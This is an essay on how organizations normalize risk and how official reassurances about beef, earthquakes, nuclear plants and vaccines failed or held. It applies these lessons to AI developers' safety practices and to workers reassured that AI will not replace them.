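Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to measure how quickly people's sense of normal weather changes. Unusual temperatures made people post about the weather, but less so if similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. The baseline depended mostly on the weather two to eight years earlier. Posts still became more negative when the unusual temperatures recurred, which suggests that people had stopped remarking on them but had not gotten used to them.

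### The argument about AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building advanced AI are prone to the same drift as NASA, however capable their systems become. They draw on Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identify four causes of this drift.

The first is *production pressure*. Competition makes safety work look like a delay, so people who want to wait have to justify waiting. The second, *false assurance from prior success*, is the mistake Feynman described. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the company takes this as confirmation of both the model and the tests, and holds the next model to a looser standard from the start.

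*Structural secrecy* means that the division of labor keeps warnings from people who could act on them, even if nobody hides anything. At an AI company, a safety team may document a problem but lack the authority to stop a release. Finally, *erosion of independent oversight* happens when regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI developers similarly write, apply and enforce many of their own safety policies.

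If this is right, a company could complete all its safety procedures and still become less safe. The argument is hard to test because the same facts can have a more innocent explanation. For example, a company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards, or it may have learned that the old policy was badly designed. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no proof that normalization is happening at AI companies.

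They propose that researchers collect successive versions of companies' safety policies and record when each rule became stricter or looser. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, or competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalizing risk. Nobody appears to have done this yet, so the argument remains a reasonable hypothesis based on analogy.

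Barkett and colleagues also discuss some weak points in the analogy. An engineer can measure the depth of a burn in an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning sign. AI companies also talk about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organization's structure stays the same, but concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically."

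### The trouble with studying only disasters

All three of these cases ended badly, which makes them a poor basis for predicting what will happen elsewhere. Suppose 800 of 1,000 organizations have gradually relaxed their safety standards, and that 1% of those 800 and 1% of the other 200 have a disaster, so relaxing standards makes no difference to the risk. Investigators who study the ten disasters will find relaxed standards in eight of them and may well conclude that relaxing standards caused those disasters.

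Barkett and colleagues say they chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. This is a fair defense of using the cases to explain drift, but it does not support the stronger claim that AI companies are heading for a disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including oil, aviation and healthcare. The review suggests that drift is common, which is a reason to doubt that it usually leads to catastrophe.

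Feynman found a better comparison within NASA in the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight but showed a similar decline in standards. Engineers had originally certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades cracked after 1,375 seconds at full power, the engineers made that the limit. Later they stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a broken blade.

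He found no such decline in the shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each new version the way a suspicious customer would, and NASA treated any error it found as very serious. Drift is therefore not inevitable, since NASA kept its standards in this department while relaxing them in others under the same budget and launch schedule. Drift also doesn't always lead to disaster, since standards for the engines slipped for years without causing an accident.

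The near-miss experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decided who would learn about a lucky escape and did not pick cases by how they ended. They are good evidence that lucky escapes can make individuals bolder, but they cannot show whether this effect lowers a whole organization's standards over several years.

### What carries over to an office

A similar drift could happen at the insurer. It might require somebody to read every letter before it goes out. In a busy month, the claims handler's manager lets the team read only one in five. Nobody complains, so he writes this into the procedure, and a year later the team reads only one in 20. He has approved every step, as NASA's officials approved their waivers, and each month without complaints has made the next step easier to approve.

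But the manager might be right to relax the rule, because the insurer's tool may have improved a great deal. The design of NASA's joint stayed essentially the same, so there was no reason to expect it to become safer with time. Under the policy test that Barkett and colleagues propose, the manager was learning if he cut back on reading because someone had counted the new model's mistakes, but taking a risk he had not measured if he did it because letters were piling up.

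Changes to the tool also make its past record less useful. Suppose the insurer has checked 600 letters in a row without finding a mistake, but the current model wrote only the last 50. If it had written all 600, they would rule out an error rate above 0.5%, but the last 50 alone rule out only rates above 5.8%. The older letters are still some evidence about the current model if the models are alike. But an upgrade can move a tool's mistakes to places where users have learned to trust it, so the insurer should not rely much on the older letters.

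The comparison with Challenger works less well for new AI capabilities, because NASA could measure the burn damage to O-rings after every flight, but nothing in the claims handler's letters shows that the tool can now decide a claim.

Shifting baselines may explain more. If the claims handler compares each model only with the last one, she may never find a series of small improvements remarkable, even if they add up to a tool that can do most of her work. A sudden jump should still stand out in that comparison. Shifting baselines could therefore make her miss gradual progress on tasks she sees the tool do, but they cannot explain her missing a jump on medical files, which she never gives it.

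Two years without layoffs are also a poor guide because, for most of that time, the tool could not do her job, so the insurer did not have to decide whether to let it. Similarly, the shuttle's flights in warm weather gave NASA little information about how the O-rings would behave at 31°F.

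## Past cases in which officials reassured the public

Reassuring others can also discourage a person from checking whether the reassurance is still true. If the claims handler's manager tested the tool in 2026 and it decided a claim correctly, he would have to tell his team that what he said in 2024 no longer held. He can avoid telling them by not running the test. British officials faced a similar choice over beef, and Japanese officials over nuclear power, with far more at stake, and some of their internal correspondence later became public. In the Italian city of L'Aquila, an earthquake disproved an official's reassurance within a week. Officials were right about the MMR vaccine, and people came to harm because parents did not believe them.

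### British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other animals. The Ministry of Agriculture acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. BSE resembled scrapie, a sheep disease that was not known to harm people, and the ministry hoped BSE would not harm people either. But nobody knew whether BSE had come from sheep, or whether it would still be harmless to people if it had.

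In *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, Van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote a senior official who told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk." Farmers were still selling visibly sick cattle for food. That February, officials proposed destroying these animals and compensating the farmers, but the minister refused, partly because he thought it would hurt exports. Removing the approximately 1,200 cases recorded by mid-1988 would have cost about £1.5 million. The government adopted the proposal that summer, after a new expert committee insisted. In November 1989 it also banned the brains and certain other offal of all cattle over six months old from human food.

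In May 1990, the government's scientific advisers warned that nobody could state categorically that there was no risk to humans from BSE. On June 7, the agriculture minister told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe." When ministers admitted some uncertainty, they said the offal ban kept all dangerous material out of food. The ban's designers had meant only to reduce exposure, and had chosen to ban tissues that were easy to remove and worth little.

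The public went on eating beef, and abattoir workers heard the reassurance too. Unannounced inspections in 1995 found that 48% of the abattoirs visited were breaking the offal rules. A representative of the enforcement staff said the staff had been given the impression that there probably wasn't a problem, which made the rules seem like "a bit of window dressing." If so, the reassurance weakened the precautions it depended on. But abattoirs also save money by breaking the rules, so one representative's account does not establish that reassurance caused the violations.

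The official BSE Inquiry reached a similar conclusion after hearing from more than 600 witnesses. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that many people believed BSE did not threaten human life, and that this affected how rigorously they carried out the safety measures. The government had introduced the measures in case BSE was deadly to humans, but had not told the people enforcing them about that possibility.

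Meanwhile, from 1990, scientists found that domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, could catch BSE from food. In 1995, doctors began to see an unusual form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in very young patients. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably caused these cases. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

This announcement came more than nine years after the first acknowledged cattle cases, but the inquiry judged that scientists had identified the probable link as early as they reasonably could. The timing of precautions is a better measure of delay. The offal ban took three years to introduce, and van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 people ate 30,000 cattle in the later stages of infection.

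The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. The government had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, but its "campaign of reassurance was a mistake." The inquiry also found that some statements did not mention that beef was safe only if people followed the precautions. The public therefore took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans, and felt betrayed in 1996.

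Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that the ministry, which was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers, covertly put beef sales ahead of public health. The inquiry denied that this was the ministry's policy. The two accounts disagree mostly about motive. Someone who thinks a risk is remote can honestly say so, but calling beef "perfectly safe" went further than the advisers' warning justified, whatever the minister's reasons.

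### L'Aquila

L'Aquila lies in one of the most dangerous earthquake zones in Italy. Small tremors began there in October 2008 and became more frequent, with 69 in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. A laboratory technician was alarming residents with earthquake predictions based on radon measurements. After a magnitude-4.1 shock on March 30, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department sent a commission of experts to the city for a meeting the next day.

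Hall (2011) reports in *At Fault?* that Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told television reporters that the situation was "certainly normal" and posed "no danger." He said scientists kept assuring him that the tremors were favorable because they were discharging energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

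De Bernardinis recorded these remarks before the meeting. At the meeting, the geophysicist Enzo Boschi said that an earthquake like the one that devastated L'Aquila in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but that nobody could rule it out completely. Two of the scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the idea that the tremors made a large earthquake less likely. De Bernardinis's lawyer said his client had only repeated what the commission's scientists had told him.

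Research on three other Italian earthquake zones had found that major earthquakes followed about 2% of medium-sized shocks that occurred during a series of tremors, so about 49 in 50 alarms would have been false. But Thomas Jordan, who chaired an international review of the events, said that such a shock can raise the short-term risk by a factor of 100 to nearly 1,000. Residents who heard only that a major earthquake was unlikely, and not that it was far more likely than usual, had no reason to spend a cold night outside.

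After the meeting, De Bernardinis and the mayor held a press conference and urged people to stay calm. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, they said that earthquakes were impossible to predict and also that the scientists did not think a major one was coming, which is itself a prediction. The commission issued no written statement, and nobody prepared the minutes containing Boschi's caveat until after the earthquake.

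Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, grew up in a family that left the house whenever the ground shook. When the shock came on March 30, he told his wife and son by phone to get outside. On the night of April 5, after the reassurance, L'Aquila had another strong tremor, of magnitude 3.9. Vittorini remembered officials saying there was no imminent danger and persuaded his wife and daughter to stay in. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude-6.3 earthquake destroyed their building and killed 309 people in the area, including his wife and daughter.

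His two decisions are the closest this case comes to a before-and-after comparison. The second tremor was slightly weaker and came late at night, when going out was more trouble, so the reassurance may not explain the whole difference. He also gave this account after a terrible loss, when people look for a reason. Nobody compared residents who heard De Bernardinis with similar residents who did not, and some who heard him may have slept outside anyway.

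Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths in the L'Aquila earthquake, and in October 2012 the trial court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* reports the court's view that the defendants' vague and incomplete information was the main, "if not sole," reason the victims stayed home. Many scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutor said he knew nobody could predict one, and that the scientists' offense was assessing and explaining the risk badly.

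The appeal judges acquitted all six scientists in November 2014, calling the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*). They reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, acquitting him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13 (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). Italy's highest court made both outcomes final a year later (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*).

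The courts eventually held the official who had reassured the public responsible for some of the deaths, and cleared the experts whose caveat had not reached the public. Boschi, one of those experts, said the scientists had realized only later that the meeting was meant to calm people.

In civil cases over the L'Aquila earthquake, judges have blamed some of the victims. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022) reports a ruling that people who died in one apartment building were 30% at fault because they had gone to bed despite two strong tremors that night. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that an appeal court denied the families of seven students any compensation for a similar reason. Courts may therefore fault people who relied on official reassurance for not recognizing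 the danger themselves.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude-9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami about 14 to 15 meters high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water disabled most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

For decades, the Japanese government and power companies told towns near nuclear plants that a severe accident could not happen. Critics called this belief the "safety myth." Before the 2011 accident at its Fukushima plant, the power company TEPCO had evidence against it. In 2002, a government research body warned that a large earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the Fukushima coast and cause a tsunami. TEPCO's engineers applied this warning to the plant in 2008 and calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters. The company was then prepared for 5.7 meters, and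 the main reactor buildings stood only 10 meters above the sea.

TEPCO's managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method behind the 15.7-meter tsunami estimate instead of building a higher wall. The company gave the estimate to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Residents were unprepared as well. Local plans covered evacuation within about 10 kilometers of the plant, but the government had to evacuate everyone within 20 kilometers. The parliamentary commission found that only about 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the first evacuation order came that evening. The earthquake had also cut off communications, so belief in the plant's safety cannot be the only reason so few knew.

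In its 2012 report, the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO had resisted new safety rules because they would disrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. In its 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency said a major cause was the widespread assumption that Japanese plants were so safe that such an accident was unthinkable. Operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

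In an October 2012 reform plan, TEPCO acknowledged a fear that adding protection against severe accidents would make people living near its plants think the existing plants were unsafe. The regulator had similarly opposed larger emergency zones in 2006 because it thought they would make the public anxious.

These statements do not prove that the safety myth caused the disaster. A seawall is expensive, and experts disagreed about the tsunami forecast. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of negligence because it found they could not reasonably have foreseen a tsunami of that size. A higher court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Belief in the myth also did not stop every upgrade. At the Tokai plant farther south, another company had recently raised a seawall from 4.9 to 6.1 meters. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 meters, and the plant kept enough power to cool its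 reactor.

### Why reassurers stop looking

The British documents show most clearly how reassuring the public can limit what officials do later. At a ministry meeting in September 1989, officials discussed mechanically recovered meat, which machines strip from bones and which could contain infectious nerve tissue. According to minutes quoted by Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, participants recognized the possible danger. They also saw that they might easily have to concede that tissues outside the proposed offal ban were dangerous too, and they agreed not to raise the subject. The government did not stop producers from using cattle backbones for this meat until December 1995.

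In February 1990, environmental health officers asked for a rule that abattoirs must cut the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull to remove the brain. The rule would have cost very little. Ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but a senior official advised against a new rule because it would "fuel debate on BSE generally." He warned that people would then ask about spinal cords, and after that about nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could practically remove from a carcass.

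After the government called beef "perfectly safe," every safety improvement implied that the statement had been wrong. If it had called the risk small, it could have reduced that risk further without embarrassment.

This also discouraged the ministry from looking for new information. Examining a random sample of slaughtered cattle would have shown how many infected animals without symptoms were entering the food supply. The laboratories had spare capacity and the cost was fairly low, but nobody in Britain did this until 1999, and then only on cattle that were not allowed into food. The ministry also kept the national laboratory service for new human diseases out of BSE policy. According to the chief medical officer for Wales, officials worried that involving it would look like admitting a risk to people.

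A short formula shows how someone might rationally turn down even a free test. Suppose a check costs c and has a chance p of finding a problem. Acting early on the problem is worth B to the reassurer, but he loses K in credibility by admitting it. If he doesn't look, there is a chance q that the problem comes out anyway, which costs him L. Then

value of checking = p(B − K + qL) − c

If B is 2, K is 5 and L is 10, the part in brackets is negative whenever q is below 30%, so the official is better off not knowing, even if the check is free. An official who expects to have changed jobs by the time the problem comes out will put q even lower. But if the official originally said "safe as long as abattoirs remove the offal" or "not with this year's model," admitting a change might do him only 1 unit of harm, and a free check would always be worth running.

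Few officials would reason this coldly, and many who stop looking simply believe what they have said. Conviction and commitment both make officials less watchful, but they lead to different behavior. Officials who are merely convinced might skip a test as a waste of time but have no reason to fear a cheap one, whereas officials committed to their reassurance will avoid it because of what it might show. The inquiry found that the government sincerely thought the risk remote, which suggests conviction, but the agreement at the meeting not to mention recovered meat suggests commitment.

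The documents cannot show how much earlier reassurances contributed to these decisions compared with other motives. The official who opposed the rule on cattle heads also worried about the meat industry and its exports, and he might have given the same advice even if no minister had ever called beef safe. TEPCO also had to consider lawsuits and the cost of shutdowns. The Challenger disaster differs from cases of public commitment because managers could gradually come to accept burned O-rings without having promised the public anything about them.

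L'Aquila offers little evidence of this mechanism, because only six days passed between the reassurance and the earthquake. The magnitude 3.9 tremor came less than five hours before the earthquake, leaving almost no time for anyone to withdraw the reassurance.

### The MMR vaccine

Officials were right to reassure the public about the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, so these failures are not a good reason to distrust official reassurance in general. In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, and suggested a possible link to the vaccine. Wakefield told a press conference that parents should have the option of separate vaccines. British health officials replied that MMR was safe and continued to recommend it.

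Twelve children selected by doctors could not show that a vaccine given to nearly every child caused autism, because many children would develop autism around the age of vaccination anyway. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002) provided better evidence by studying about 537,000 Danish children. They found that autism was no more common among the vaccinated, with a relative risk of 0.92, and ruled out an increase in risk of more than about 25%. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed another 657,000 Danish children and ruled out an increase of more than about 2%.

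Many parents did not believe the reassurance. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Measles spreads so easily that about 95% of children need vaccination to prevent outbreaks, so even moderate disbelief could lead to outbreaks. England and Wales had 56 confirmed measles cases in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 led to more than 1,200 reported cases and killed a young man. Many of the patients were teenagers whose parents had turned down the vaccine a decade or more earlier.

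*The Lancet* retracted the paper in February 2010, 12 years after publishing it. Britain's medical regulator had just found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and unethically in the research, and it struck him off the medical register that May.

The health officials had also shown that they would act on bad news. In 1992, Britain withdrew two brands of MMR after monitoring linked their mumps component to meningitis, usually mild, and it kept using a third brand. Canada had dropped the same component earlier, so Britain was not especially fast, but its officials did admit a real fault in a vaccine they were promoting.

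Health officials refused to offer separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines on the National Health Service, partly because doing so would have suggested that they doubted the combined MMR vaccine. This resembles the beef ministry's decision to take no action on cattle heads, but the health officials had a better reason. Giving three vaccines one after another leaves a child unprotected for longer, and no evidence showed that it was safer. An official who rejects a precaution to protect a reassuring message has therefore not necessarily stopped paying attention. It also matters whether the precaution would have reduced a real risk.

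### How the cases compare

| Case | Was the hazard changing? | Did the speakers keep monitoring? | Did they state the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | Yes, as the epidemic grew and controls came in | Partly, but they delayed or avoided important studies | Often not |
| L'Aquila | Yes, the short-term risk had risen | Yes, seismologists tracked the tremors | No, the experts' caveat did not reach the public |
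| Fukushima | Hardly, but estimates of it rose | Partly, but they did not act on the results | No |
| MMR | No | Yes, and they withdrew two brands | Largely, since official advice listed known side effects |

Monitoring did not prevent the bad reassurance at L'Aquila. Seismologists reported every tremor above magnitude 2.5 to civil protection officials as it happened, but the message that reached residents did not reflect what the seismologists knew. At Fukushima, a calculation made three years before the tsunami predicted the wave height almost exactly, but nothing at the plant changed as a result. Monitoring a hazard helps only if somebody is willing to revise the public statement or the precautions when the results change.

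In the three failures, officials also left out the conditions their reassurance depended on. Beef was fairly safe if abattoirs removed the offal, the plant was safe if no wave exceeded the height it was designed for, and staying indoors was safe if the building could withstand a strong earthquake. If officials had stated these conditions, people would have known what to check. But all four cases are famous for how they ended, so they cannot show how often reassurance goes wrong. The most important difference between MMR and the other three is that the reassurance about MMR was true.

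### Reassurance about AI

AI is changing faster than any of these hazards. The claims handler's company replaced its AI model twice in two years, whereas the infectious agent in BSE did not change every few months. What the manager told her was true in 2024, while "perfectly safe" went beyond the evidence even when the minister said it. It is therefore more important for reassurance about AI to state the conditions under which it holds. The claims handler would know when to ask again if she were told "This model cannot handle a medical file", but not if she were told "AI cannot do your job".

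Claims about AI also lose their conditions when they reach the public. Yakubovich limited his 2024 remarks to what businesses needed at the time, but readers then saw a headline saying that AI could not replace them. Similarly, the public heard De Bernardinis's remark about a glass of wine on television but not the caveat Boschi gave in a meeting.

The incentives are partly different with AI. Britain's agriculture ministry owned the brains of infected cattle and was reluctant to give samples to leading American researchers. Employers don't have that kind of control over evidence about AI, because the companies that make the models advertise new abilities and outside groups test the models. Commitment to an earlier reassurance is therefore unlikely to keep a rise in AI capabilities secret. It could more easily stop a manager from testing a new model on his own department's files, which nobody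 outside the company can do for him.

The claims handler is also better placed than a shopper in 1990, who could not examine a steak for BSE, because she can test the tool on a file she has already settled. If she is wrong to feel safe, she may lose income or a chance to retrain, which is serious but gives her more time to recover than the people of L'Aquila had. The insurer she works for also controls much of the danger, since it can keep its staff even after the tool can do their work, whereas officials could not prevent the earthquake.

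Little direct evidence shows that people who reassure workers about AI become less watchful. Altman publicly called his earlier predictions about jobs wrong, and Cappelli described how well language models had handled Ricoh's insurance claims, so neither man was ignoring inconvenient facts. Cappelli kept his conclusion after one of the main arguments for it failed, perhaps because he was committed to it, or perhaps because he had other good arguments. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had also committed themselves in public, but they revise their dates every few months, so readers expect changes and another one does them little harm.

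An experiment could test the idea more directly. Researchers could ask a random half of managers to tell their teams in writing that AI cannot do the team's work, and ask the other half to write about something else. After the next AI upgrade, the researchers would count how many managers in each group tried the new model on that work and how many told their teams what they found.

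## What happens when reassurance is contradicted

Suppose the claims handler's manager does test the new model in 2026 and finds that it can decide many of his team's claims. He tells the team, contradicting what he said two years earlier. The claims handler might start testing the tool herself and looking into other work. She might also not care, or decide that her manager doesn't know what he is talking about and ignore whatever he says next.

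### Whether warnings undo a sense of safety

Warnings that AI will take jobs raise people's concern, but giving an earlier date does not seem to raise it further. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The texts said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline.

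Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about job loss, and said whether they supported a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment, but shorter timelines generally did not raise it more than longer ones. The forecasts did not change which policies people supported.

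Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced. People may have found 2060 more believable than a date two years away, though the experiment did not test how credible each date seemed. With roughly 600 people in each group, chance could also easily make one forecast's effect statistically significant and leave another's just short.

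Fear can also change people's plans without making them prepare for different work. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers in spring 2022. On average, respondents saw a 35% chance that they would lose a job to automation within ten years. The researchers then showed a random half how their own guess compared with the average guess of people in the same occupation, taken from an earlier survey. Some learned that their peers saw a higher risk than they did, and others that their peers saw a lower one.

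Among workers whose own guess was at least 50 points too low by this standard, the stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union rose by 9.3 percentage points. Their intentions to retrain or change occupation did not clearly change. In the group that received no information, the most fearful workers were also the most inclined to do both, so from a survey without the experiment, one would have concluded that frightening people makes them retrain. The evidence on this is mixed, because workers did become more willing to train when Lergetporer and colleagues told them how automatable their occupations were.

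Joining a union is a reasonable way to prepare if the threat comes from how an employer uses AI, because a union can bargain over that. But it doesn't help the claims handler find out whether the tool can read a medical file.

The good news in Golin and Rauh's experiment was a more personal form of reassurance than a message about the whole economy. It did not clearly reduce people's intentions to retrain or change occupation, which is some evidence that reassurance does not make workers passive. But the figures came from other workers' guesses and did not describe any limit on what machines could do. People also stated their intentions in the same short survey, before any reassurance could have worn off or become outdated.

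### Why a weak response does not implicate reassurance

Years of hearing that AI cannot replace people might explain the limited response to Menon and Zhang's forecasts. To show this, researchers would have to compare how much a warning affects people who have and have not received reassurance.

Suppose workers rate their worry from 0 to 100, and a warning raises it from 40 to 50 among those who were never reassured. If the warning raises worry from 30 to 40 among reassured workers, the reassurance made them calmer without weakening their response to the warning. If their worry rises only from 30 to 33, the reassurance did weaken their response. Menon and Zhang measured only the average response of people who had heard different things about AI before the survey, so their results fit either case.

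A weak response has other possible explanations. By March 2024 ChatGPT had been out for more than a year, and many participants must already have heard similar forecasts. Some may have believed the forecast but expected other people to lose their jobs. Others may have doubted it because it rested on expert opinion about the future. The claims handler might react more strongly if she instead saw the tool settle one of her own files correctly. People may also have learned to ignore such forecasts because earlier ones proved wrong.

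### False alarms as a rival cause

Tornado warnings are a good place to look for this effect because most are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where a larger share of past warnings had been false, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

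False alarms increased tornado casualties about as much as longer notice reduced them. The researchers concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by warning of more tornadoes if doing so also meant more false alarms. If warnings about AI work the same way, issuing them early and often as a precaution may not make people safer.

Survey results have been different. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched their answers to five years of tornado warning records. On average, close to 88% of the warnings in participants' counties had been false. Participants guessed 39%, and their guesses did not correlate with their county's actual false-alarm rate. The actual rate also did not predict whether they had taken protective action, such as sheltering, after a warning.

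People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action, perhaps because people who go to the basement for every warning remember the wasted trips. When asked how they would respond to a false alarm, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess those warnings.

The two kinds of study have different weaknesses. Simmons and Sutter counted real casualties but did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, so tornadoes may be deadlier in places with many false alarms for some other reason. In surveys, people report their own behavior, but they do so from memory, and anyone killed by a tornado is left out. Other research is also divided. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective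 action, but also a winter weather experiment in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

People know within an hour whether a tornado warning was correct, but a warning about AI can stay unresolved for years. It can also be right about the technology and wrong about jobs. Someone who read in 2024 that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 may consider the forecast a false alarm if she still has her job, even if AI can now do much of her work.

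### The forecast about radiologists

The best-known failed warning about AI and jobs is mixed in this way. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten years after that prediction, the United States had about 10% more active radiologists and a severe shortage of them. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

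Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Hinton speak in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice failed mainly because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and Hinton was not an expert on the rest of the job or on how hospitals and insurers work. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

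Even that narrower prediction was too early, but it looks more plausible each year. Most radiology models that Gans describes look for one finding in one type of image. By September 2026, some systems were generating preliminary interpretations or suggesting diagnoses, according to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026). Confident mistakes remain a problem, and in August The Decoder covered a test of whether models refer cases to a human radiologist when they should.

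The warning did harm. Eight years after the forecast, a young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of it. Some of those people might have become radiologists, whom hospitals now need.

People then began to use the failed warning as reassurance. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN report republished by a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how technology executives at Davos and a White House paper on AI cited radiology in January. Gans similarly thinks radiologists' success should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival shows that the air is safe.

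Radiologists' experience is informative about other workers only if those workers face similar conditions. Radiologists have had payment rules, licensing and growing demand to protect them, and a claims handler may have none of these. The radiologists' record up to 2026 also reflects the models hospitals were using then. It is good evidence that AI can take over a task without eliminating the job, but weak evidence about what the newest model can do in an insurance office.

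Nobody seems to have measured whether people who know about the radiology forecast respond less to later warnings about AI. If they do, the technology leaders' 2026 retreat from their own job-loss predictions may have had the same effect. Warning workers should help if reassurance has made them less watchful, but if failed warnings are the cause, another premature one would make them even less watchful.

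Workers can guard against both problems by requiring stronger evidence before making larger sacrifices. Giving up a medical specialty because of a forecast makes sense only if the forecast is very likely to be right, but even a warning that is probably wrong can justify trying the tool on an old file. In an invented example, the trial costs an insurer $50, finding a jump in the tool's capability a month earlier saves $10,000, and one file reveals the jump 60% of the time. A warning with only a 1 in 100 chance of being right justifies that trial, because the expected saving is $60.

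### Trust after a failed assurance

A failed reassurance is like a tornado that strikes without a warning. A 2015 study by Ripberger and others found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intentions to respond to future warnings. Similarly, if the claims handler stops trusting her manager because he was wrong about the tool, she may ignore him when he tells her to retrain.

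Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In research supporting this *asymmetry principle*, people rated how various news events at a nuclear power plant in their community would affect their trust. Their ratings indicated that bad news would lower trust much more than good news would raise it.

Workers can sensibly lose more trust in a manager after one wrong statement than they gain after one correct statement. Suppose a careful manager is wrong one time in 20 and a careless one is wrong half the time. A single wrong statement multiplies the odds that the manager is careless by 0.50/0.05, or 10. A correct statement multiplies the odds that he is careful by only 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. He therefore needs four correct statements to make up for one mistake.

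The asymmetry is stronger for some people than for others. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events had more effect on trust. It also examined prior beliefs, because people who already distrust a technology may give bad news about it more weight. Two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), found evidence that existing trust, as well as the type of news, affects how people respond. Staff who have trusted a manager for ten years, for example, would probably still trust him after one outdated statement about software.

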